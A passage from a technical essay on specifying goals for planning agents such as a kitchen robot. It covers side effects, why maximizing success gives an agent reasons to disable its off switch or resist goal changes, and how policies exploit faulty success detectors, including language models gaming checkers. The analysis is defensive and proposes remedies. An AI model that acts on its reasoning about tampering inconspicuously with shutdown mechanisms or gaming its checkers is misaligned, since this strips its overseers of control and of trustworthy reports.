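The result also covers ordinary goal predicates. "The cupboard is eventually open" has the form F goal. It specifies no order of events and nothing to avoid, so it is no harder to state than "the cup is on the shelf". The obstacle to a guarantee is the lack of a deadline. A goal such as "the cupboard is open within 500 steps" allows a guarantee, because the outcome is known after 500 steps. But time limits are clumsy to write in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that even "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms. People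 would therefore want a language with a shorthand for time limits.

Designers who need a goal without a deadline can still get a guarantee if they know the smallest nonzero transition probability. In the cupboard example, knowing this would put a limit on the number of presses. The theorem covers the worst case, so agents may still learn such goals in practice.

### Agents that follow formulas

Recent agents can follow many formulas they never saw in training. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) converts each formula into an automaton, which tracks progress much as a reward machine does. It then searches the automaton for a sequence of steps that satisfies the formula. Each step has one condition to achieve and another to avoid, and a single policy receives the whole sequence as input.

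The policy needs to see the later steps because they can affect how it should carry out the current one. Suppose the robot can complete the first step in either of two rooms, but one of them locks once the robot is inside. A policy that sees only the first step may choose that room and then be unable to complete the second step. This problem resembles aliasing in the Attribute Planner.

Despite this risk, looking at one step at a time can work well. Across four formulas in a simulated world of coloured zones, the agent in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) succeeded 95% of the time and violated the formula 4% of the time, compared with 9% and 23% for DeepLTL, an earlier method whose policy receives a sequence of steps.

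*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) made a broader comparison of six methods in four environments, including both of these. Methods that can take the whole task into account performed worse as the number of predicates grew. The methods that handled this growth better were short-sighted and relied on environment-specific rules to filter what the policy observes. The one-step agent uses such a filter, which may account for part of its advantage.

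Simulators also make these tasks easier by giving the agent the truth value of each predicate. In the 19 environments of SpecRLBench, the software computes these values from the simulator's internal state. Guo and colleagues also left out grasping, so their robot arm moves to coloured regions or avoids them but never picks anything up.

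## Side effects, pursuit of certainty and resistance to correction

An agent can meet its goal in ways that its owner would have forbidden, even when a simulator supplies the correct truth value for every predicate. For example, a kitchen robot whose goal is to have the cup on the shelf could break every glass on the counter while putting it there, or disable its off switch so that nobody can interrupt it.

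### What the goal leaves out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user's mother is stuck in a burning building, so the user sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump is also set to make any future in which the user presses its "regret button" extremely unlikely, and a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

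The explosion depends on a graded score that rises with the mother's distance from the building. With the predicate "the mother is outside the building", throwing her further would gain nothing. But the predicate is also true if she falls from a window and breaks her neck, which is what happens in the essay once the user rules out explosions. Given a yes-or-no condition, the pump discards the futures that fail it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, so if a fatal fall was three times as likely as a rescue, it remains three times as likely.

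Yudkowsky argues that people overlook such outcomes because they never consider plans they would reject. Each fix still allows other bad outcomes, and he concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. His conclusion is plausible for a device that can bring about almost anything physically possible. A kitchen robot has far fewer ways to get a cup onto a shelf, so a short list of extra conditions might prevent most of the harm it could do, though the list has to grow with the robot's abilities.

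In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, not whether an AI could understand or predict them. The distinction matters because a capable robot may correctly predict that breaking the glasses will upset its owner, and still break them if its goal covers only the cup.

### All else being equal

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal does not explicitly prescribe. Most side effects are harmless, such as a robot's battery running down. A classical planner does not distinguish these from harmful ones, because it allows any fact outside the goal to change.

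People usually mean something narrower when they state a goal. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, propose that a goal is a condition people prefer to its opposite, all else being equal. Let γ be the condition and let β stand for everything else about the outcome. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) is at least as good as (not γ, β)

for every β that is possible both with and without γ. If the glasses are intact either way, the owner prefers the cup on the shelf. If they are broken either way, the owner still prefers the cup on the shelf. But the definition does not rank "cup on the shelf, glasses broken" above "cup in the sink, glasses intact". A planner with the goal "the cup is on the shelf" does rank them that way, since only the first outcome counts as success.

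Wellman and Doyle give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse than many in which it has no bananas.

The narrower reading is closer to what people want, but it rarely lets an agent choose between plans. It favours one plan over another only if the first achieves every goal that the second does and leaves everything else identical. The second condition is almost never met, because any movement changes the angles of the robot's joints. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals cannot be the only basis for choosing actions. They treat goals as useful approximations to fuller preferences, partly because a goal gives the planner a simple test for when to stop.

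Whether a condition counts as a goal can also depend on the attributes used to describe outcomes. Suppose someone wants to wear a raincoat when out in the rain, but not otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate attributes, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. Wellman and Doyle show that wearing the coat becomes a goal if the same outcomes are described with different attributes, chosen so that wearing the coat can vary while the others stay fixed only when it is raining.

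People can want a combination of conditions without wanting each one on its own. A robot's owner may want "the old shelf is down and the new shelf is up" in the kitchen, but not want the old shelf down without a replacement. If someone stops the robot between the two steps, the kitchen is worse than before the robot started. Interrupting an agent can therefore do harm, even when its full goal is good.

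### Why a yes-or-no goal does not limit effort

A goal such as "the cup is on the shelf" can lead to extreme behaviour, even though it looks modest because a robot cannot achieve it more than once. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk published by MIRI, its director Nate Soares explains why, using the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom has to fill a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Yudkowsky used the same scoring rule in an earlier MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*, and noted that it seems harmless.

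One problem is again that the score leaves out harms, which Soares addresses in a fuller version with −10 for flooding the workshop and −1,000,000 for killing someone. The other is that the broom maximizes its expected score, which for a score of 1 or 0 is simply the probability of success. Even at 99.9%, it can increase its expected score by using spare resources to make success slightly more likely. It might keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak, or in case "full" requires water slightly above the brim.

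*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. A system that has to make only 1,000 paperclips might use all its resources to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its sensors were working.

The same reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose the kitchen robot fails 0.1% of the time for mechanical reasons, and there is a 0.9% chance that someone switches it off before it finishes. Its probability of success is about 0.999 × 0.991 = 0.99. If it can disable the switch without otherwise lowering its chance of success, that probability rises to 0.999. A robot that maximizes the probability of success will disable the switch, and would do so even if the gain were much smaller.

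A short delay can change this result. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, disabling the switch isn't worthwhile if it takes even one extra step, because 0.999 × 0.99 is 0.989. With γ = 0.999, it is worthwhile if it takes up to nine extra steps.

If the owner stops the robot whenever they notice it tampering with the switch, tampering is worthwhile for the robot only when the chance of being noticed is below about 0.9%. Close supervision therefore weakens the incentive to tamper, but it also makes inconspicuous methods the most valuable.

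A predicate does at least limit what the robot can gain. A robot with a 0.99 chance of success can raise that chance by at most 0.01, so a penalty of 0.01 for touching the switch is enough. If the robot instead earns 1 for every cup it washes, it may gain far more by staying switched on, and the penalty has to be larger to match. Goals that an agent can finish therefore have the advantage of limiting the benefit of extreme measures, but they don't limit the harm those measures do.

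### When an agent would resist correction

Disabling an off switch is one way to resist correction. Others are hiding from the owner or preventing a change of goal. The argument that an agent would do such things has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting their outcomes.
2. Its predictions cover correction, including how its own actions affect whether people switch it off or change its goal.
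3. Correction lowers its chance of success, as its current goal defines success.
4. It can prevent correction at a cost smaller than the gain.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. An agent that makes no predictions could still learn a habit of avoiding people if doing so happened to bring more reward during training.

The third premise is false when a correction helps, for example when the owner stops the robot from dropping the cup. Some researchers want agents to be uncertain about their goal and to treat people as the source of information about it, so that they usually see correction as helpful. Taylor and colleagues object that the usual incentives return as soon as such an agent becomes confident in a wrong goal. An agent that takes "the cup is on the shelf" as its exact and final goal starts with no such uncertainty.

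Designers could instead score the agent on whichever goal is current when it finishes. Changing the goal from shelf to sink would then not in itself lower the robot's score. But if the robot succeeds 80% of the time with the shelf and 99% with the sink, it would gain by getting the owner to ask for the sink. Soares describes the same problem with a suspend button. If the system scores 1 for suspending itself after someone presses the button, it has a reason to get the button pressed whenever suspension is easier than the task.

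Subtracting 0.19 from the score for the sink would make both goals worth 0.80. The robot would then have no reason to influence the owner's choice, but also no reason to preserve it. Soares points out that equalizing the scores in this way is equivalent to setting the probability of a button press to zero. The system would not tamper with the button, but it would accept a software update that deleted the button's code.

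Soares wanted a method that lets people switch between goals, gives the system no incentive to influence the switch, and gives it an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no method that did all three.

### How many goals favour avoiding shutdown

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how often an agent would avoid shutdown if its goal came from training. Training may leave it unclear what the agent has learned to pursue. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could earn the same rewards by pursuing either the coin or the end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

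Krakovna and Kramar consider every reward function that is consistent with the agent's behaviour in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and compare reward functions as follows:

1. Take a reward function under which shutting down is the best choice.
2. Find a state that the agent can reach and return to indefinitely, and swap its reward with the reward for being shut down.
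3. Carrying on is now the best choice, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. It could collect the shutdown reward only once.

The swap affects only states that never came up in training, so the new reward function is just as consistent with the training behaviour as the original. If there are n suitable states, each function that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the functions that favour either outcome favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

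A state is suitable if repeated visits to it, after discounting, are worth more than one immediate visit. More states qualify as the discount factor γ rises. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, the state qualifies when the agent can reach it within 22 steps for γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps for γ = 0.99.

The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from those consistent with training, and that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation. The random-draw assumption fits poorly when the agent's owner sets the goal. The proof also requires rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly. If the episode ends when the cup reaches the shelf, the agent can collect the reward for a goal state only once, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

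The robot still has a reason to avoid shutdown while it is carrying the cup. But when a goal has an end point, this incentive lasts only as long as the task, which supports part of the original claim that such goals make agents easier to stop.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, but a reward built from a predicate can be. Suppose the robot receives −1 on every step until the cup is on the shelf, it needs ten steps, and γ = 0.9. Finishing the task is then worth −6.1. If shutdown ends the episode, being switched off after one step is worth only −1, so the robot would do best to get itself switched off. If the penalties continue after shutdown, being off is worth −10, so the robot would do best to avoid shutdown. Whether the robot seeks or avoids shutdown therefore depends on how designers convert the predicate into a reward.

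### What this means for the Attribute Planner

Zhang and colleagues did not test their planner for these problems, so the following is analysis of its design, not an experimental result.

The planner can account for a side effect only if it changes an attribute. A complete target specifies the final value of every attribute, so it rules out unwanted changes to any of them, at least at the end of the task. A partial target leaves some attributes free. In the crafting game, for example, the target is a single item, and Zhang and colleagues leave the rest of the inventory unspecified because it does not matter in that game. The planner's 99.8% success rate therefore does not measure how many materials it wasted.

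The planner has no information about changes outside the vocabulary. Suppose the kitchen robot can move the cup from the table to the shelf carefully, with an 80% success rate, or sweep the glasses aside and succeed 85% of the time. If no attribute covers the glasses, both movements count as the same transition. Training favours sweeping because it succeeds more often, and the transition table records only the higher success rate.

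Like Soares's broom, the planner always prefers a 0.999 chance of success to 0.99. But unlike the Outcome Pump, it can plan only through attribute sets and transitions it recorded during training. It could plan to disable its off switch only if it had an attribute that changes when the switch stops working, a recorded transition that changes that attribute, and better success rates afterwards. It also has no attribute for its own goal, so it cannot plan to prevent the owner from changing it. The second premise of the argument for resistance is false for this planner, so elaborate schemes are very unlikely.

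The robot could still learn to avoid correction without representing it. If people sometimes switch the robot off near the kitchen door and the software counts the interrupted attempts as failures, its estimated success rates for transitions near the door will fall. The planner will then favor routes away from the door, where people are less likely to stop the robot. Designers could reduce this effect by excluding interrupted attempts from the success-rate calculation and from the policy's training.

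Adding the attribute "the off switch works" lets people require a working switch, but it also lets the planner represent a broken one. During exploration, the agent earns a bonus for rare transitions, so breaking the switch for the first time would earn one of the largest bonuses available. Designers would have to protect the switch while the agent explores as well as when it pursues a goal.

These protections come from a small vocabulary and limited experience, and a reward-based agent with the same restrictions would have many of the same protections. A planner with a richer model of the world could recognise more side effects in advance, but it could also find more ways to avoid correction.

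### Protecting attributes

The most direct remedy is to add attributes for things worth protecting and require them to hold throughout the task. If "AND the off switch works" were only added to the goal, the robot could disconnect the switch during the task and reconnect it at the end. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study planning where a given condition must stay false at every step. Their methods learn which states inevitably lead to that condition, so the planner can avoid them. In the Attribute Planner, designers could delete every edge that changes a protected attribute.

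People may not think of everything that needs protection. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Shun Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) treat every feature as protected unless the user has explicitly permitted the agent to change it. This can rule out every plan, for instance if the robot cannot reach the cup without moving a tray and nobody has said whether it may. The agent can then ask. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

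Both approaches require the agent's description of the world to include the relevant features. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) points out that this description might include only features related to the task. In its example, an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If the description omits the rug, the agent cannot know that it needs permission.

More attributes also make the planner harder to train. Deleting edges does not prevent accidents, because the transition table records how often an attempt succeeds but not where failed attempts end. A transition that succeeds 90% of the time looks the same in the table whether its failures leave the cup in place or knock over a protected glass.

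Some side effects occur no matter how the robot acts. For these, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* proposes modestly changing the environment instead of the agent. An owner could put the glasses away first, which requires no new attribute and no retraining.

### Penalizing side effects

A penalty for side effects still lets the robot cause one when the benefit is large enough. Suppose one route succeeds 95% of the time but changes an attribute outside the goal, while another succeeds 90% of the time and changes no such attribute. With a penalty of 0.03 per changed attribute, the robot takes the first route (0.92 against 0.90). With a penalty of 0.1, it takes the second. People therefore have to choose a weight, and using named conditions was meant to make that choice unnecessary.

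The weight is hard to choose because, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes, side effects and task progress may have different units, and people differ in how tolerant they are of side effects. Designers also cannot foresee every side effect, partly because agents often work in settings unlike those they trained in.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) define harmful side effects by how they affect what other agents can do. Blocking the kitchen door is then worse than moving a spoon, because it can prevent someone else from reaching their goal, whereas counting changed attributes treats the two alike. They convert the problem into ordinary planning with costs, so existing planners can solve it. The planner needs a model of the other agents as well as of the kitchen.

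More general penalties compare what happens if the agent acts with what would happen if it did nothing. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal to summarize the world in a few key features, predict their probabilities in both cases, and penalize the difference. They object that this also penalizes the benefits of success. A system that builds a house for someone changes that person's life, so it could reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the person out.

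They suggest not penalising effects that follow causally from achieving the goal. The agent would then not be penalised for changes to the occupant's life after the house is built, but it would be penalised for tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials. They acknowledge that the distinction is imperfect, because a later collapse caused by bad design also follows from having built the house and so would go unpenalised.

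### Accepting less than the maximum

If maximizing the probability of success causes the trouble, designers could set a level that is good enough. The simplest version, called satisficing, accepts any plan that reaches a threshold. If the threshold is a 99% chance of putting the cup on the shelf, the ordinary plan meets it with the off switch still connected, but so does the plan that disables the switch, which has a 99.9% chance. Taylor and colleagues point out that satisficing works well only if the agent finds easy plans before extreme ones.

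A quantilizer ranks actions drawn from a reference distribution, such as the movements a person might make, and chooses at random from, say, the best 1% instead of taking the single best. This limits how much optimising for success can raise the probability of a dangerous action. If the action has a probability of one in a million in the reference distribution, the quantilizer chooses it at most one time in ten thousand. The difficulty is finding a distribution in which ordinary actions are safe and the best 1% are also likely to complete the task.

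Aspiration-based designs specify which expected results are acceptable and choose a policy that produces one of them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) presents a planning algorithm that calculates such a policy from a model of the environment. An aspiration can cover several quantities at once, so an owner could ask for an average of at least 95 deliveries and at most one broken glass per hundred trips, without deciding how many deliveries a glass is worth. Because the condition applies directly to the average, an aspiration can also express "95% reliability is enough", which neither rewards nor temporal formulas can do.

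An aspiration alone does not rule out extreme plans. Suppose the aspiration is to succeed between 95% and 99% of the time. The plan that disables the off switch succeeds 99.9% of the time, which is above the range. But a robot that follows this plan 96% of the time and otherwise does nothing succeeds 95.9% of the time, which is within the range. The aspiration removes the reason to disable the switch but does not forbid it. The 2024 design therefore uses at least one secondary criterion to choose among the actions that fit the aspiration. If that criterion is meant to limit side effects, designers again have to decide how to measure them.

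The Attribute Planner could use a similar rule. The owner might require a 70% chance of success and have the planner choose the route that meets this requirement while changing the fewest other attributes. The planner would then have to track both the chance of success and the number of other attributes changed for each partial route. It would also need reliable estimates of success rates, since an overestimate could lead it to choose a route that falls short of the requirement.

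## What happens when the attribute detector is wrong

The Attribute Planner uses the detector to measure the success rates in its transition table, to choose its next step, and to decide when to stop, so a misread image can cause errors in any of the three.

### Where the detector acts

The detector identifies the agent's current attributes, which the planner uses to locate the agent in the graph. During training, the detector's output also determines whether each attempt counts as reaching its target, which sets the policy's reward and the entry in the table. The agent stops the task when the detector's output matches the target. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent with a learned detector "considers a local task complete when it decides the attributes have changed appropriately".

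A false positive is a report that a condition holds when it does not. A false negative is a report that it does not hold when it does. For the kitchen robot, they have these effects:

| Job | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the current state | The detector reports a cup in an empty gripper, so the robot carries nothing to the shelf | The detector misses the cup in the gripper, so the robot goes back to fetch it |
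| Scoring a training attempt | A failure earns a reward of 1, and the table overstates the success rate | A success earns 0, and the table understates the success rate |
| Ending the task | The robot stops with the cup on the counter | The robot carries on with the cup already on the shelf, and may knock it off |

Mistakes in reading the current state are often harmless, because the planner reads the attributes again after every action. If a passing shadow causes a misreading, the detector will probably get the next image right. But if it makes the same mistake on every similar image, the robot can repeat a useless action indefinitely, as it does when aliasing blocks a move.

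If the detector gives a false positive at the end of a task, no later reading will correct it. This weakens the argument that a goal with an end point gives people a natural moment to check the result. After a false positive, that moment comes too early and with a report of success. If the detector keeps giving a false negative, the moment may never come.

Scoring errors can change the robot's route. In the earlier example, moving the cup straight from the sink to the shelf succeeds 50% of the time, and going via the table succeeds 72% of the time. Suppose failures on the direct route leave the cup on the counter in front of the shelf, and the detector counts half of them as successes. The recorded success rate for the direct route is then 75%, so the planner chooses it and the real success rate falls from 72% to 50%. False negatives can have the same effect. If the robot's arm hides 40%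 of the cups that arrive from the table, the recorded rate for that route falls to 43%, and the planner again chooses the direct one.

Errors also add false transitions to the graph. A single misreading during exploration can create two, one into the wrong attribute set and one out of it. Most will do little harm, because the agent rarely practises transitions it has seldom seen, and it records a low success rate when it tries them and fails. However, an exploration policy that gets a bonus for rare transitions also gets it for misreadings, so it has some incentive to seek out states where the detector's output is unstable.

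### A test with a weaker detector

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of detector errors in the block-stacking task. With a million labelled examples, the detector's error rate was below 0.1%. With 10,000 examples, it was 1.4%, and the planner's performance on multi-step tasks fell by 0.9%.

The planner seems to have recovered from most misreadings. A task of three to eight moves needs four to nine readings, including one at the start. If each reading had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrong, 5% to 12% of tasks would contain at least one error. The true loss could be zero or several percentage points, though. Zhang and colleagues ran each evaluation task 1,000 times, and at a success rate of about 67%, two such sets of trials can easily differ by four percentage points by chance.

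A more serious limitation is that the block-stacking policy learned from random actions, not from rewards. Each image the detector misread gave the policy one slightly wrong example to imitate, but training did not push it towards states the detector misjudges.

The policies for the grid worlds and StarCraft were trained on rewards, but their observations already contained the attributes. The paper therefore has no experiment in which a policy was trained on rewards computed from the output of a detector trained on images, which is the case where detector errors are most dangerous.

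### How many accepted states are real successes

What an error rate of 1.4% means for the robot depends on how rare success is. Suppose the cup is on the shelf in 1% of the states the robot can reach, and the detector accepts 99% of those states and 1.4% of the rest. (The 1.4% is borrowed from the test above, which did not report false positives separately.) Out of 10,000 states:

- 100 are real successes, and the detector accepts 99 of them.
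- 9,900 are failures, and the detector accepts about 139 of them.

The share of accepted states that are real successes is therefore

99 / (99 + 139) ≈ 42%

The detector is right about 98.6% of all states, but most of the states it accepts can still be failures if few states meet the goal. If 10% of states met the goal, 89% of the accepted states would be successes, but if only 0.1% did, 7% would be. A report of success is therefore least trustworthy for goals that the robot would rarely reach by accident, such as a tower of four blocks.

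The same arithmetic helps explain why false positives usually harm training more than false negatives. If a detector misses half of the successes but accepts no failures, all 50 states it accepts are real successes. If it recognises every success but also accepts 10% of failures, it accepts 100 real successes and 990 failures.

In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), Lin, Baweja and Held compared the two kinds of error by randomly flipping rewards while a robot arm learned to reach a target position. The arm learned the task even with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as false positives became more common. They explain that a false positive encourages the agent to return to the wrong state, whereas the agent can still earn rewards in other successful states after a false negative.

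Lin and colleagues therefore designed a reward with no false positives, which the agent earns only when its observation exactly matches the goal image. An exact match almost never happens with a real camera, so they relied on hindsight replay to generate rewards. Their method performed about as well as training with the true state, including on a task where the robot had to push a rope into shape.

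A less extreme option is to require more confidence before accepting a state. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge videos of a robot's attempts, and accepts an attempt only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives in a check against 40 hand-labelled attempts. If a stricter threshold in the kitchen example reduced the detector's acceptance rate to 80% for successes and 0.2% for failures, the share of accepted states that are real successes would rise from 42% to 80%.

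False positives are the main problem in some settings but not all. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) found that correcting only false successes removed 72% to 90% of the error in one part of the training signal. But replayed attempts from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, contained 97 false failures and 45 false successes.

### Agents that exploit the detector's mistakes

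The 42% figure assumes that the robot is equally likely to end up in any accepted state, but training changes this. The share of final states that are real successes will be much higher than 42% if the robot learns the real task, though it can also fall to zero.

Suppose the detector classifies a cup on the counter in front of the shelf as being on the shelf. The robot can put the cup on the counter in three steps, while putting it on the shelf takes ten. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 0.81 for the counter and 0.39 for the shelf. The best policy is therefore to put the cup on the counter every time, and the robot records a perfect success rate without ever completing the task. A single false positive among the reachable states is enough to cause this, as long as the robot can find that state and return to it.

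Random errors would not have this effect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models, which also give rewards of 1 or 0. If the false-positive rate is a, the false-negative rate is b, and errors are random, the average reward is

a + (1 − a − b) × r

where r is 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure. With a = 0.014 and b = 0.01, a failure earns 0.014 on average and a success earns 0.99, so the robot still has a strong reason to prefer the shelf. If it kept putting the cup on the counter, it would receive a reward only about once in 71 attempts. But a trained detector normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so a cup on the counter that fools it once will keep fooling it.

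Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a checker makes mistakes matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat them. Much of the controlled evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained language models on arithmetic problems and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. Rejecting every correct answer written in English had the same effect, because one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

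Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then received the reward, so the reward provided little signal for improving accuracy.

The damage also depended on what the model had to do to trigger the error. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word but still did mostly correct arithmetic. Its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. By analogy, a robot may still learn most of its task if its detector accepts a cup on the very edge of the shelf, but it may stop picking up the cup if the detector responds to a closed cupboard door instead.

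These outcomes are hard to predict from a detector's accuracy before training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up worse, probably because the errors consistently pushed their answers in one direction.

Some policies never exploit the detector's errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), language models learned to write programs using incomplete tests that accepted some wrong ones. These errors added 8.4 percentage points to the training reward but made almost no difference to performance on separate tests. The models kept making the same kinds of mistakes but didn't learn to make them more often. In *CriticHack* (2026), by contrast, training a robot policy against a learned visual judge made both real successes and attempts on the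 wrong object more common.

An agent cannot solve this problem just by distrusting its rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that receives the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it cannot tell from its readings alone whether the false reward comes from the shower or the cakes. They prove that if any pattern of errors is possible, no agent can get its worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible agent.

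An agent can partly remedy this by choosing at random among highly rewarded states, as a quantilizer does, instead of always taking the best one. In the kitchen example, choosing at random among all accepted states would succeed 42% of the time, which is better than always choosing the counter. Everitt and colleagues find that this approach works best when good states greatly outnumber the misjudged ones. As a second remedy, they consider giving the agent information that does not depend on the faulty signal, such as a person's judgement.

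### Adding the policy's own states as negative examples

How easily a policy can exploit a success classifier depends largely on which failures are in the classifier's training data. Designers can try to anticipate the policy's mistakes. In *PAKT* (2026), a person controls the robot to collect images of near misses, such as a part that is not fully inserted, and the classifier stays fixed after training on them. This reduces false positives for the mistakes people anticipate, but a policy may find other mistakes that the classifier counts as success.

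An early method for finding those mistakes automatically was VICE, which Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. People supply examples of successful states, and training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to tell the successful examples apart from the policy's states.
3. Train the policy to reach states that the classifier rates as likely successes.

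Suppose the policy finds that the classifier wrongly rates a cup on the counter as a success. Images of the cup on the counter then fill the policy's data, and the next round of training uses them as examples of failure. The classifier's rating for them drops, and the policy has to find a different state that the classifier rates highly.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random actions, and with a reward based on the true success condition. These are the average final distances from the goal over five runs, when the agent had to reach the goal at least once:

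| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walking on four legs | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the walking robot finished further from its goal than the 3 metres at which it started. VICE did better than the fixed classifier on all three tasks. It even beat the true success condition at pushing, probably because the classifier's rating rises gradually as the object approaches the goal, while the true condition gives no reward until the object arrives. VICE also had a better average than the true condition at walking, but those results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much.

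VICE trains its classifier to treat all the policy's states as failures, including real successes, and this becomes a bigger problem as the policy improves. If a state is equally common among the success examples and the policy's states, the best the classifier can do is give it a 50% probability of success.

The classifier may also learn an irrelevant difference between the two groups. If people photographed the successful examples in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the classifier can separate them by the light and give a low rating to every state the robot reaches. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe this problem in imitation methods that train a classifier in the same way. They treat the policy's states as unlabelled, meaning that some may be successes, and report large improvements both for these methods and for ordinary reward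 classifiers.

### Asking people about likely successes

VICE's only information about which states are successful comes from the original examples. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had people answer questions during training. At fixed intervals, the robot takes the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question and shows the image to a person, who says whether the task is complete. The classifier then trains on the answer.

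A more common approach in machine learning is to ask about the examples a classifier is least sure of, which for a yes-or-no question means a probability near 50%. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well but give no figures for the comparison. They argue that the classifier does not need to be accurate everywhere, as long as it does not give the policy false successes to exploit. Suppose it wrongly rates a cup on the counter at 98% and rates a blurred image of the sink at 50%. The uncertainty rule would leave the error on the counter in place and ask about the sink, where the policy has little reason to go. Most of the uncertain states are also failures, which are easy to find without human help.

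They tested four methods on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. Each figure is the success rate over ten trials:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed every time, so the remedies clearly helped. Their exact success rates are less certain, because a policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time.

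The questions help the two methods that use them in different ways. Without VICE, a "no" corrects a false positive by adding a labelled failure to the training data. With VICE, a "no" adds nothing, because every state the robot visits already counts as a failure, but a "yes" adds a successful example, which counteracts VICE's tendency to treat real successes as failures. The combination may have done so well because VICE suppresses false positives and the questions limit the false negatives it creates.

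Asking only about likely successes also leaves some wrong rejections uncorrected. If the classifier confidently rejects a cup that is upside down on the shelf, the robot will probably never ask about it. This matters less for training if the robot can learn another way to succeed, but the robot will still fail to recognise that the task is finished whenever the cup lands upside down.

It is important that the classifier learns from the answers. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals, without correcting the faulty one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough when the errors had only limited the models' progress. When the errors had made performance collapse, the researchers needed it on every second step, and the models usually kept triggering the errors anyway. In the mug task, the robot asked only one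 question per 250 steps, but each answer could change the reward for all later training. The settings are too different to compare these numbers directly.

Corrections may also need to continue as long as the policy is learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained language-model judges on the inputs that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

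The Attribute Planner has no process for correcting its detector, which Zhang and colleagues train before exploration and then leave fixed. Designers could add one by regularly asking people to check the states that the detector most confidently accepts as reaching a target. But updating the detector would not correct the success rates already in the transition table, because those were counted using the old detector. The agent would have to rescore saved images from its earlier attempts or repeat the attempts.

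## How reliable current automatic success judges are

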